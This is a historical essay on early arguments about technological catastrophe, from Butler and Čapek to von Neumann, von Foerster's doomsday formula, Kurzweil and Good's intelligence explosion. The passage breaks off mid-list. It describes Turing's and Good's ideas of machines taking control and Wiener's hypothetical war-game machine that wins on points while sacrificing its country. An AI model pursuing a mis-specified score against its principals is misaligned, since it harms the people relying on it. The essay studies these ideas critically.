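# The origins and framing of early arguments about the risks of transformative technology

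## What was being claimed, and what made the claim thinkable?

Between the 1950s and the early 2000s, a scattered group of mathematicians, engineers, novelists and internet correspondents argued that fast technological change could end human civilisation or damage it permanently. Their worries included machines that design better machines and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. They published in magazines, novels, conference papers and email lists more often than in academic journals. The mathematician John von Neumann warned of the dangers in 1955, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote about self-improving machines in 1965. The engineer Eric Drexler published a book on nanotechnology in 1986, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge an essay on superhuman intelligence in 1993, and the computer scientist Bill Joy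 a magazine article on several such dangers in 2000. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the worst cases "existential risks", meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Many of these people read one another, and some repeated what they had read without saying so. Who took what from whom is a historical question, separate from whether the arguments are right, because a claim can be true or false whether its author copied it or came up with it.

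### Three claims

Three claims recur in this literature, usually mixed together.

One argument was that people invent things faster than they change their laws, treaties and habits. A society that needs thirty years to absorb a major invention will cope with one a century but fall steadily behind if one arrives every decade. This is a problem even if no single invention is especially dangerous.

Another argument concerns technologies that amplify themselves. A factory has to make twice as much poison to do twice the harm. But if something copies itself, somebody has to build only the first copy, and after thirty doublings there are more than a billion. Later authors extended the reasoning to machines that improve their own design, where ability grows instead of number. That extension needs an extra assumption. Bacteria need only food to keep doubling, but a self-improving machine must keep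 finding improvements, and these might get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them.

The remaining claim is that the worst outcome cannot be undone. Engineers learned to build safe boilers largely from boilers that burst. Learning from failure requires survivors and another attempt. If a failure would leave neither, people have to get the precautions right beforehand, by reasoning alone.

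The claims make a much stronger case together than separately, because together they mean that there is little time to foresee a mistake, a small mistake can grow, and nobody gets to correct it. But each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that institutions adapt quite well, for example, does not address the claim about replicators, which are machines or organisms that copy themselves.

### How extinction became an idea

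None of this could trouble people who thought humanity indestructible, as educated people did for most of Western history, according to the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, from Hear This Idea, summarises his book on the subject. Aristotle supposed that people had discovered and lost each art and science infinitely many times. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. If whatever is valuable always returns, or exists in plenty elsewhere, the universe is no worse off when one species on one planet dies out. Christian belief in the apocalypse did not disturb this confidence, because Judgement Day reveals the meaning of history and souls live on after it, while extinction would simply remove humanity from a universe that carried on, without revealing anything.

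Fossils further weakened the belief that species could not die out. When the naturalist John Ray noticed that some fossils matched no known animal, he suggested that the animals were still alive in unexplored places. This explanation became untenable after Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct species, the mammoths and mastodons. Darwin then placed humans among the animals. Moynihan also considers probability theory important, because Thomas Bayes's rule let people estimate the chances of events that had never happened.

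Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the academic study of existential risk, list conditions that overlap with Moynihan's but extend later. They add the weakening of religious accounts of the end of the world to the contributions of Cuvier and Darwin. They also add scientific agreement on a mechanism that could kill everyone. Until the second half of the 20th century, the only such mechanism scientists agreed on was the slow running down of the universe under the second law of thermodynamics. This later condition matters because a person can accept that humans might die out as the mammoths did and still see no way for humans to bring it about.

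Moynihan openly tells this history as a story of progress, because he wanted a counterexample to historians who use the past to discredit present values. His history also leads up to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded and where Moynihan worked. That doesn't make his chronology wrong, but it is a reason for a little caution.

Novelists wrote about human-caused catastrophe before scientists did. A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* (1863) muses that an immense boiler will one day blow up the earth. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into *The World Set Free* (1914). In Alfred Stewart's *Nordenholt's Million* (1923), denitrifying bacteria wreck the food supply, an early example of a catastrophe caused by something that replicates itself. Beard and Torres credit such fiction with drawing attention to the subject, but they also cite Bostrom's warning about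 "good-story bias", which is that writers choose disasters that make good reading, while dull ones may be more likely.

### The machine that replaces its maker

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, was a young emigrant in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machine evolution, he first published an anonymous dialogue on the theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in 1862. On 13 June 1863, The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

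Butler began by observing that machines had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, in a tiny fraction of the time animals had needed to evolve. He argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines much as natural selection shaped animals. People kept making machines better able to regulate themselves, and he expected this ability to serve machines as intellect had served humanity. He concluded that people were building their own successors. He anticipated the objection that machines do not breed and replied that they already helped to make other machines, although he thought independent reproduction was a very remote prospect.

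Butler's humans do not die out, because the machines need them for maintenance. Man becomes to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", well fed and possibly happier than before. Butler then called for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that anyone who objected that this was impossible proved that human servitude had already begun. The argument is clever because it counts failure to act on the warning as confirmation of it. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant it, since he also contemplates a fertile union between two steam engines in the same letter.

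Later summaries have overstated Butler's claim. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits him with the first mention of human extinction through self-improving machines, but he described domestication. Extinction by artificial beings is closer to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which was staged in Prague in 1921 and brought the word "robot" into general use, from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh, which a company sells by the thousand, first as labourers and then as soldiers. They rise up and kill every human but one. Having lost the formula for their own manufacture, they face extinction themselves, until two of them fall in love. Butler described a process without a villain, whereas Čapek's story includes a company with shareholders, customers and an order book.

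### The atomic scientists

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the sea, as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts. The bomb would heat the nearby air until light nuclei collided hard enough to fuse. The energy released would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. Such a reaction would be both self-amplifying and irreversible, and physicists could try to calculate whether it would happen.

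Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. To estimate the gains, they looked mainly at collisions between nitrogen nuclei, since oxygen nuclei are much more stable, and separately checked the hydrogen in steam rising from the oceans. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which radiate energy that escapes through the transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres could have reached them, and a further cooling effect would then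 have set in.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is less confident on its last page than on its first. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but adds that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments make further work "highly desirable". The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, dates the report to 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein has not seen it and cannot say whether the wartime reasoning was the same. Retellings tend to omit these doubts. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of Trinity, Konopinski simply "demonstrated that it could not happen".

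It is also unclear how much risk the scientists would have accepted. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Yet by Buck's account, he would have stopped the tests only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. He also noted that, as far as he knew, Compton never corrected Buck.

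Another physicist, Percy Bridgman, made a more general objection before the underwater bomb test of 1946. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens far inside new territory, so a calculation covers only the dangers people have thought of. Nuclear Secrecy describes a 1979 study in which Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood ruled out igniting the air or the sea. Igniting the oceans would take twenty times their actual deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. That result does not answer Bridgman's general objection, which was about how far anyone should trust such calculations in advance.

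Teller had already written to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour, not in physics. By then, many of his colleagues had turned to politics. Beard and Bronson describe how project scientists in Chicago helped advance the Franck report of June 1945, which foresaw an arms race and opposed a surprise attack on Japan, and then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test (Beard and Torres say five), and they stood at two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs. The setting is chosen by people at the *Bulletin*, not measured, and the Clock presents catastrophe as both near and avoidable.

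The boldest early attempt to bring atomic weapons under control failed. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. They reasoned that inspectors could not enforce a mere promise not to build bombs, because much of the work needed to build a reactor also helps to build a bomb. Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations in June. Under it, no state could veto punishments, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system worked. The Soviet Union demanded that the bombs be destroyed first, and neither side gave way.

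### Von Neumann's argument

In June 1955 *Fortune* published *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955). Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to make the hydrogen bomb possible and now sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. The magazine had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, and The Free Press notes how cheerful most of them were, but von Neumann was not.

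Von Neumann argued that for some 150 years, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Because human reaction times and habits set the pace, faster machines mainly enlarged the area over which people acted rather than shortening the time things took. The size of the earth limits that expansion, and he thought the limit was close. It showed first in weapons, since a nation might now lose a war in less time than it needed to devise a defence. His version of the claim about speed was therefore partly a claim about space, and he did not attribute the crisis to accident or human error.

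*One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a post on the blog Fabius Maximus, reprints nearly all of the von Neumann material that follows. His examples were cheap nuclear energy, automation, better communications and deliberate control of the climate. All were useful but could also be used for destruction, and most had global effects. The knowledge needed to improve a region's weather, for example, could also be used for climatic warfare. He concluded that the danger came from technological power itself, and that the more useful a technique was, the more it might destabilise.

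He then argued against prohibition, writing that "For progress there is no cure." The parts of technology depend on one another so closely, he argued, that only a halt to all progress would work in the long run. Governments that tried to separate secret science from open science had managed it for perhaps five years. A ban would reward whoever broke it, so it would need a worldwide enforcer, which could exist only if the international conflict were already over. People would accept such restraint only after the disasters they feared had happened. He thought abolishing war would be better, but doubted that fear would be enough to bring that about. The remaining option was a long series of small, correct decisions.

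The passage on enforcement reads like a verdict on Baruch's plan, although von Neumann's example was military secrecy. Several of his forecasts failed. Energy did not become free within a few decades, and nobody controls the climate. The record on bans is mixed. Beard and Bronson point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They also cite estimates that up to 56 states may have had the capacity to start a nuclear weapons programme, while only ten ever built the weapons. Evidently, partial restraint has been possible without a world government. Von Neumann could answer that these treaties limit weapons but not the underlying science, and that he had asked for lasting restraint.

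### Framing and borrowing

Framing here means choosing what to compare a danger with, whom or what to name as its cause, and which response to make look natural. Butler compared machines to a rival species, which makes war or surrender look natural. Čapek's comparison was with exploited labour. The ignition problem looked like a laboratory hazard, so the obvious response was a better calculation. Von Neumann described a planet running out of room through nobody's fault, and his remedy was good judgement exercised day by day.

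Borrowing is taking over another author's premise, example, form of argument or authority, with or without acknowledgement. The four leave different traces.

Premises are the hardest part of an argument to trace. By 1955 many people believed that technology was advancing faster than politics, and a later author who says so may have got the idea from von Neumann, from a newspaper or from no specific source. Only a quotation or a citation settles which. A reference list shows only that the author knew of a work, and magazine essays and emails seldom have one.

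Examples are easier to trace because they carry details, including wrong ones. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) and Hackaday both place the ignition report six months before Trinity, and both leave out Marvin. Two writers are unlikely to make the same two mistakes independently, so one probably copied the other or both used the same faulty source.

An author can borrow the form of an argument without borrowing any of its words. Somebody could apply Butler's trap, in which the impossibility of stopping proves that it is already too late, to genes or computers without mentioning steam engines. The best evidence of such borrowing is an acknowledgement or, failing that, the same unusual sequence of steps.

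Borrowed authority is usually easy to see because it relies on a famous name. Leo Szilard wanted Albert Einstein to sign the 1939 letter that told President Roosevelt about the bomb because Einstein was famous. But whether the famous person held the view in question needs checking. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints only the end of von Neumann's essay, where he hopes that humanity will come through and asks for "patience, flexibility, intelligence". It omits his case against prohibition, which makes his position seem milder than it was.

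Publication dates can rule out borrowing but cannot prove it, and they are misleading when a text circulated privately before it was printed. Similar wording or ideas, without other evidence, may be independent invention. Verne's exploding boiler, from Paris, and Butler's ruling machines, from Christchurch, both date from 1863. Nothing suggests that either man had read the other, and both lived among steam engines.

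## Where did the claim of ever-faster progress come from?

The argument that laws and habits cannot keep up with inventions depends on inventions arriving faster than they used to. People said that they were long before anyone tried to measure it. The American historian Henry Adams was one of the earliest to try, using coal as his measure.

### Henry Adams and the coal figures

Adams wrote *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) as a chapter of his memoirs. He used coal to measure progress because people in the nineteenth century had judged their own progress by coal output. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, about a 64-fold increase. Much of the increase came from better engines, which by 1900 drew three to four times as much power from each ton as in 1840, so the tonnage needed to grow only about 16 to 21 times.

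Adams checked the rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that figure every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought this was accurate enough for his purposes, but he didn't name a ship from 1835 to compare it with.

He admitted that he had no figures for the years before about 1820. Remarking that "theory may assume what it likes", he suggested a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century, then carried the same rate back to 1400, citing Columbus and Gutenberg. He also extrapolated forwards, predicting that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. The human mind had always managed to react to new forces, he wrote, but now it "would need to jump". Yet he also considered that the mind, like a vegetable, might reach its limits of growth. The possibility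 of such limits became the standard objection to later versions of his law.

Five years later Adams gave specific dates in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances pass between solid, liquid and gas. Adams supposed that human thought also passes through phases, each lasting only the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He gave the "mechanical" phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the religious phase before it would have lasted 90,000 years. The electric phase after it would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would fall in about 2025.

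Adams's dates depend on counting in years. If the mechanical phase is counted as 3,600 months, its square root is 60 months, so the electric phase ends in 1905 instead of 1917. A law of nature would give the same date in either unit. Adams did offer the scheme as a figure of speech for physicists to correct, and he was vague about what would happen at the limit. He suggested that thought might settle into a long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as water turning to steam.

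In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind technological forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) count Adams among the overlooked forerunners of the idea of a technological singularity. They say he predicted "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. In Adams's essay, that phrase describes the twentieth century as a whole, and 2025 is the fallback date. They offer no evidence that later writers had read him, so he may have anticipated the idea without influencing them.

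### A remark in an obituary

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote this long memoir for the American Mathematical Society after his friend von Neumann died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life, which he said gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

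Ulam gave no date for the conversation and no data or formula. He did not put the sentence in quotation marks or say which of the two men had supplied the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer, when sending him a first draft, that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline but expected to have time for changes. Later writers are more definite. Fisher and Severini report that von Neumann "is said to have noted" the approaching singularity, and present Ulam's words as von Neumann's.

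In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value becomes infinite. Near an "essential" singularity, the function comes as close as you like to every possible value. It is doubtful that either man meant anything so exact, since Ulam wrote only of the appearance of a singularity. The sentence is also a weaker forecast than its reputation suggests. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam says that von Neumann had thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War and had, fortunately, been wrong.

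### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether progress could approach a mathematical singularity depends on how its speed relates to its size. Let x be the quantity that is growing, x0 its starting value, t time and k a constant.

If the speed of growth is proportional to x, then dx/dt = kx. The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), which is exponential growth. The doubling time is constant, about 0.69/k, and x is finite at every date.

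Now let the speed be proportional to the square of x, so that dx/dt = kx². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to

x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

This is hyperbolic growth. As t approaches 1/(k·x0), the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and x becomes infinite. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.01 per year, the two kinds of growth begin at the same speed and then part company:

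| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles in fifty years, then in twenty-five, then in twelve and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. The exponential one takes more than 69 years for each doubling, and nothing special happens to it in the hundredth year.

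Only hyperbolic growth, then, has a singularity. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), observing that many who expect machine intelligence to run away argue only for exponential growth. He added that such growth depends on the scale. The logarithm of an exponential quantity plots as a straight line, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence that would settle which picture is right. For the same reason, the "bend" where an exponential curve seems to take off depends on how the axes are drawn.

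Adams's ten-year doublings were exponential, so they implied no final date. To get one, he had to let the phases shrink, with each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He stopped after two square roots. If he had continued, the phases would have approached one year in length but never fallen below it, and the series would still have had no final date.

### The population that was to become infinite

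In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their formula for the human population contained a literal singularity, with the number of people becoming infinite on that date.

The three authors began with animals that cannot cooperate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can talk to one another and form coalitions, so the three suggested that a larger human population might be better at protecting and feeding itself, and that its growth rate would rise with its size. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of people N, the yearly increase is proportional to N times N, which gives the squared equation. They fitted the power to 24 estimates of world population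 from the time of Christ to the 1950s, rather than fixing it at two in advance, and got 2.01. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the mathematician Brad Willms calls the model "surprisingly accurate" for human history.

Their fitted formula was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. The fraction 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on 13 November. The authors put the uncertainty at five and a half years either way, so nobody could take the Friday seriously, and Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that it was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. One printed constant looks wrong. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left until doomsday, whereas its own formula makes it 0.503. The slip does not affect the date.

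The formula gives a population of 2.8 billion for the beginning of 1960. The actual figure was about 3 billion, according to the Worldometer data in Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024). This 7 per cent error is about the same as the authors reported for their data as a whole. The formula gives 96 billion for the beginning of 2025 and 131 billion for the middle of that year, but the world had around 8.3 billion people in 2026, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

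The authors thought their extrapolation was modest. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, while they were reaching only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. The extrapolation was short in years, but in population it ran from 3 billion people to infinity. They cheerfully admitted that the formula, when run backwards, put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

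The formula stopped fitting the population because it required the growth rate to keep rising. It needed about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3 per cent by 1994 and 53 per cent at the start of 2025, the last of which is more than human births could produce. The actual growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The total population kept pace with the formula for another thirty years, while the required rate was still modest. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the population fell behind in about 1993, although Willms puts it still ahead of the curve in 1994.

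Meanwhile people were having fewer children. The authors had asked for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to roughly halve the birth rate, perhaps by taxing families with more than two children. Nobody built a worldwide one, but IBTimes UK puts today's birth rate at slightly under half that of 1960. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics but thinks the authors mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a universal law.

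Von Foerster may not have believed in the date. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced him as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race", but according to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the magazine also reported that he wanted a striking way to show where rapid growth leads. An infinite population is impossible, so the formula was bound to fail by 2026. A singularity in a formula shows that the formula stops applying, but not what will happen instead. Population growth slowed decades before that date, without anyone being "squeezed to death", as the paper had predicted our great-great-grandchildren would be.

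When the predicted date came, UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) wrongly described the model as one of exponential growth. This mistake is common, and it makes a large difference here. An exponential forecast that held the formula's 1960 growth rate constant would have taken its 2.8 billion people in that year to 7.3 billion by 2025, which is slightly too low.

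### Moore's law and Kurzweil's chain of curves

The best evidence for the claim came from computer chips. The engineer Gordon Moore noticed that manufacturers were fitting more and more components onto each chip, and the trend was named after him. According to Walsh, the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years since 1975. That is a million-fold increase over forty years. Walsh also cites Koomey's law, which says that the number of calculations a computer can do with a given amount of energy had doubled every nineteen months since the 1950s.

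These are counts of physical things, transistors and calculations, and they cover more doublings than Adams's coal figures. Concluding from them that machines will become more intelligent takes another argument, because a machine might do the wrong thing faster. Walsh borrows Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. Vinge's 1993 essay made "the Singularity" a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Extending the trend from chips to technology as a whole is a further step, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took in 2021 when he wrote of "Moore's Law for everything", a phrase that Fisher and Severini quote.

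The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas would later alarm Bill Joy, tried to justify that step. He conceded that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. But engineers then turn to a new technology that builds on the old one, and a new S-curve begins. According to Fisher and Severini's description of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil saw a cascade of such curves, each steeper than the last, which together produce exponential growth. He called this the law of accelerating returns.

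Whether a chain of S-curves leads to a singularity depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose that every new technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off. If each takes twenty years, performance grows exponentially but stays finite at every date. If the first takes twenty years, the next ten, the next five and so on, the infinite series fits into forty years. The internet essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already relied on shrinking intervals of this kind in 1996. If the intervals shrink too slowly, however, they don't add up to a finite time, even though the chain keeps getting steeper. Because exponential growth alone has no final date, Kurzweil needs a threshold to arrive at his date of around 2045, and he uses the merging of human and artificial intelligence. A different threshold on the same curve would give a different year.

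Kurzweil also applied the law far beyond computers. He traced growing order and intelligence from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and tools to the Singularity, and expected intelligence eventually to spread through the universe. Adams had similarly applied his law to everything from the instincts of apes to the age of electricity. In both cases, the recent part of the curve is based on measurements of coal or chips, but the older part depends on someone's choice of which events count as milestones. Milestones may be closer together towards the present because events are speeding up, or because the person choosing them knows more about recent history.

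### Curves that level off

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who had studied how complexity grows in large systems, supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book but rejected its conclusion. In his view, anything that grows under competition has a natural limit, so Kurzweil had mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential.

The logistic equation, the usual equation for an S-curve, shows how easy the mistake is. It adds a ceiling L to exponential growth: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L). When x is a hundredth of L, the term in brackets is 0.99, and growth is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling the relative growth rate has fallen by half, and near the ceiling it approaches zero. Early data therefore give little sign of a ceiling, let alone its height. Von Foerster's group knew this equation well, since biologists had used it successfully for fruit flies and bacteria in dishes. They set it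 aside because they thought human cooperation would overcome the limits.

Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off. This was a large concession, because his law can't be used to predict when that will happen. But Modis had trouble predicting the levelling off too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent of people. Fisher and Severini compared this with current use in the United States, which is about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional and warned that new data could change it.

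A percentage should be the easiest case for an S-curve because it cannot exceed 100. Modis chose a suitable shape but set the ceiling too low. Technology in general has no such obvious maximum, and Fisher and Severini object that fitting an S-curve to all of history assumes the limit that the curve is supposed to demonstrate. The objection applies equally to Kurzweil's exponential. Modis once claimed to have done more logistic fits than anyone in history, but experience with fitting curves does not help a forecaster know which curve the future will follow.

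### The price of new ideas

In their 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors examined how much improvement a given amount of research produces. Fisher and Severini report the group's finding that research productivity across many fields may be halving about every thirteen years. Bloom's group found sharp declines in farming and cancer research as well as in computer chips.

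Fisher and Severini treat this as a problem for people who expect ever-faster progress. They are right, but it does not show that progress has slowed. The rate of improvement depends on the number of researchers and what each achieves. If productivity halves every thirteen years while the number of researchers doubles, the rate stays the same. That requires the number to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year, which is possible for a while but not indefinitely if the researchers are human. A technology can follow a smooth exponential curve for decades while each doubling takes more research effort than the one before.

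Adams had noticed the growing numbers too. He estimated that the people pursuing new forces had increased from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and he took this as a sign of acceleration. On Bloom's accounting, the increase partly reflects the extra labor needed to make discoveries. If it took a hundred times as many people to keep discoveries coming, they had become harder to make.

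The dependence on researchers also connects the technology curves with von Foerster's work on population. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology allows more people to live. While that loop held, growth could be hyperbolic. The loop weakened when people used their growing wealth for something other than larger families. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that the singularity was "cancelled" when population growth slowed. He adds that artificial intelligence might revive it by turning money into researchers without anyone having to raise and educate them.

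That would restore the loop only if the machines' discoveries funded enough additional machine research to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding anything new. Rapid improvement in AI systems would not establish this, since it could come from ever-larger spending on a single technology, as faster chips partly did. Economists would have to measure whether a given sum spent on research had begun to achieve more, in farming and medicine as well as in computing.

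## Who first argued that machines would improve themselves beyond human control?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would outstrip people and take control. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, described how this might happen, with a machine designing a better machine, which would design a better one still. Good has the best claim to the argument in its modern form, but it had precedents. Samuel Butler had written in 1863 that people were building their own successors, and John von Neumann had lectured in the 1940s on machines that build more complicated machines.

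### Automata that build automata

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949. He argued that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler ones, so each generation is simpler than the last. Most machines make things simpler than themselves, as a machine tool does when it cuts bolts. Above the critical level, he argued, automata can copy themselves or build something more complicated. The process could then become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more capable than itself.

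The threshold would explain why nobody had seen this happen, since every machine of the 1940s might have been below it, but engineers might still be unable to reach it. Von Neumann gave no warning in these passages, and he was discussing complexity, which does not always make a machine cleverer.

In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing described how computers might learn and improve. He thought it probable that "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. His machines improved by learning, not by designing their successors. He also went straight from superior ability to control, which needs a separate argument because the most capable member of a group, such as the best player in a chess club, does not necessarily run it.

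### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people could lose control of machines less intelligent than themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) defended Butler against people who believed that a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that reviewed its past games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the mobility of its pieces. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame.

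Wiener's main concern was speed. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not realize they should switch it off until it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that anyone starting a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

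His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the games' scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

The novelist Jack Williamson had told a similar story in *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots ordered to guard people from harm lobotomise those who resist. Wiener compared the problem to slavery, since an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both. Neither the story nor the comparison requires machines to improve without limit, and Wiener expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning for a long time. His warning would therefore stand even if Good's argument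 failed.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good returned to the idea over two decades, and later cited a book review he had written in 1951 as an early statement of it. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he argued that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, leading to an "explosion". People would hand over all the problems of science to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

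Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched how to build such a machine. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, and presumed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to connect themselves.

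The best-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Most of this long paper concerns memory and meaning in the brain, and the explosion takes up only a few sentences. Set out in steps, with the unstated one included, the argument is:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
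2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
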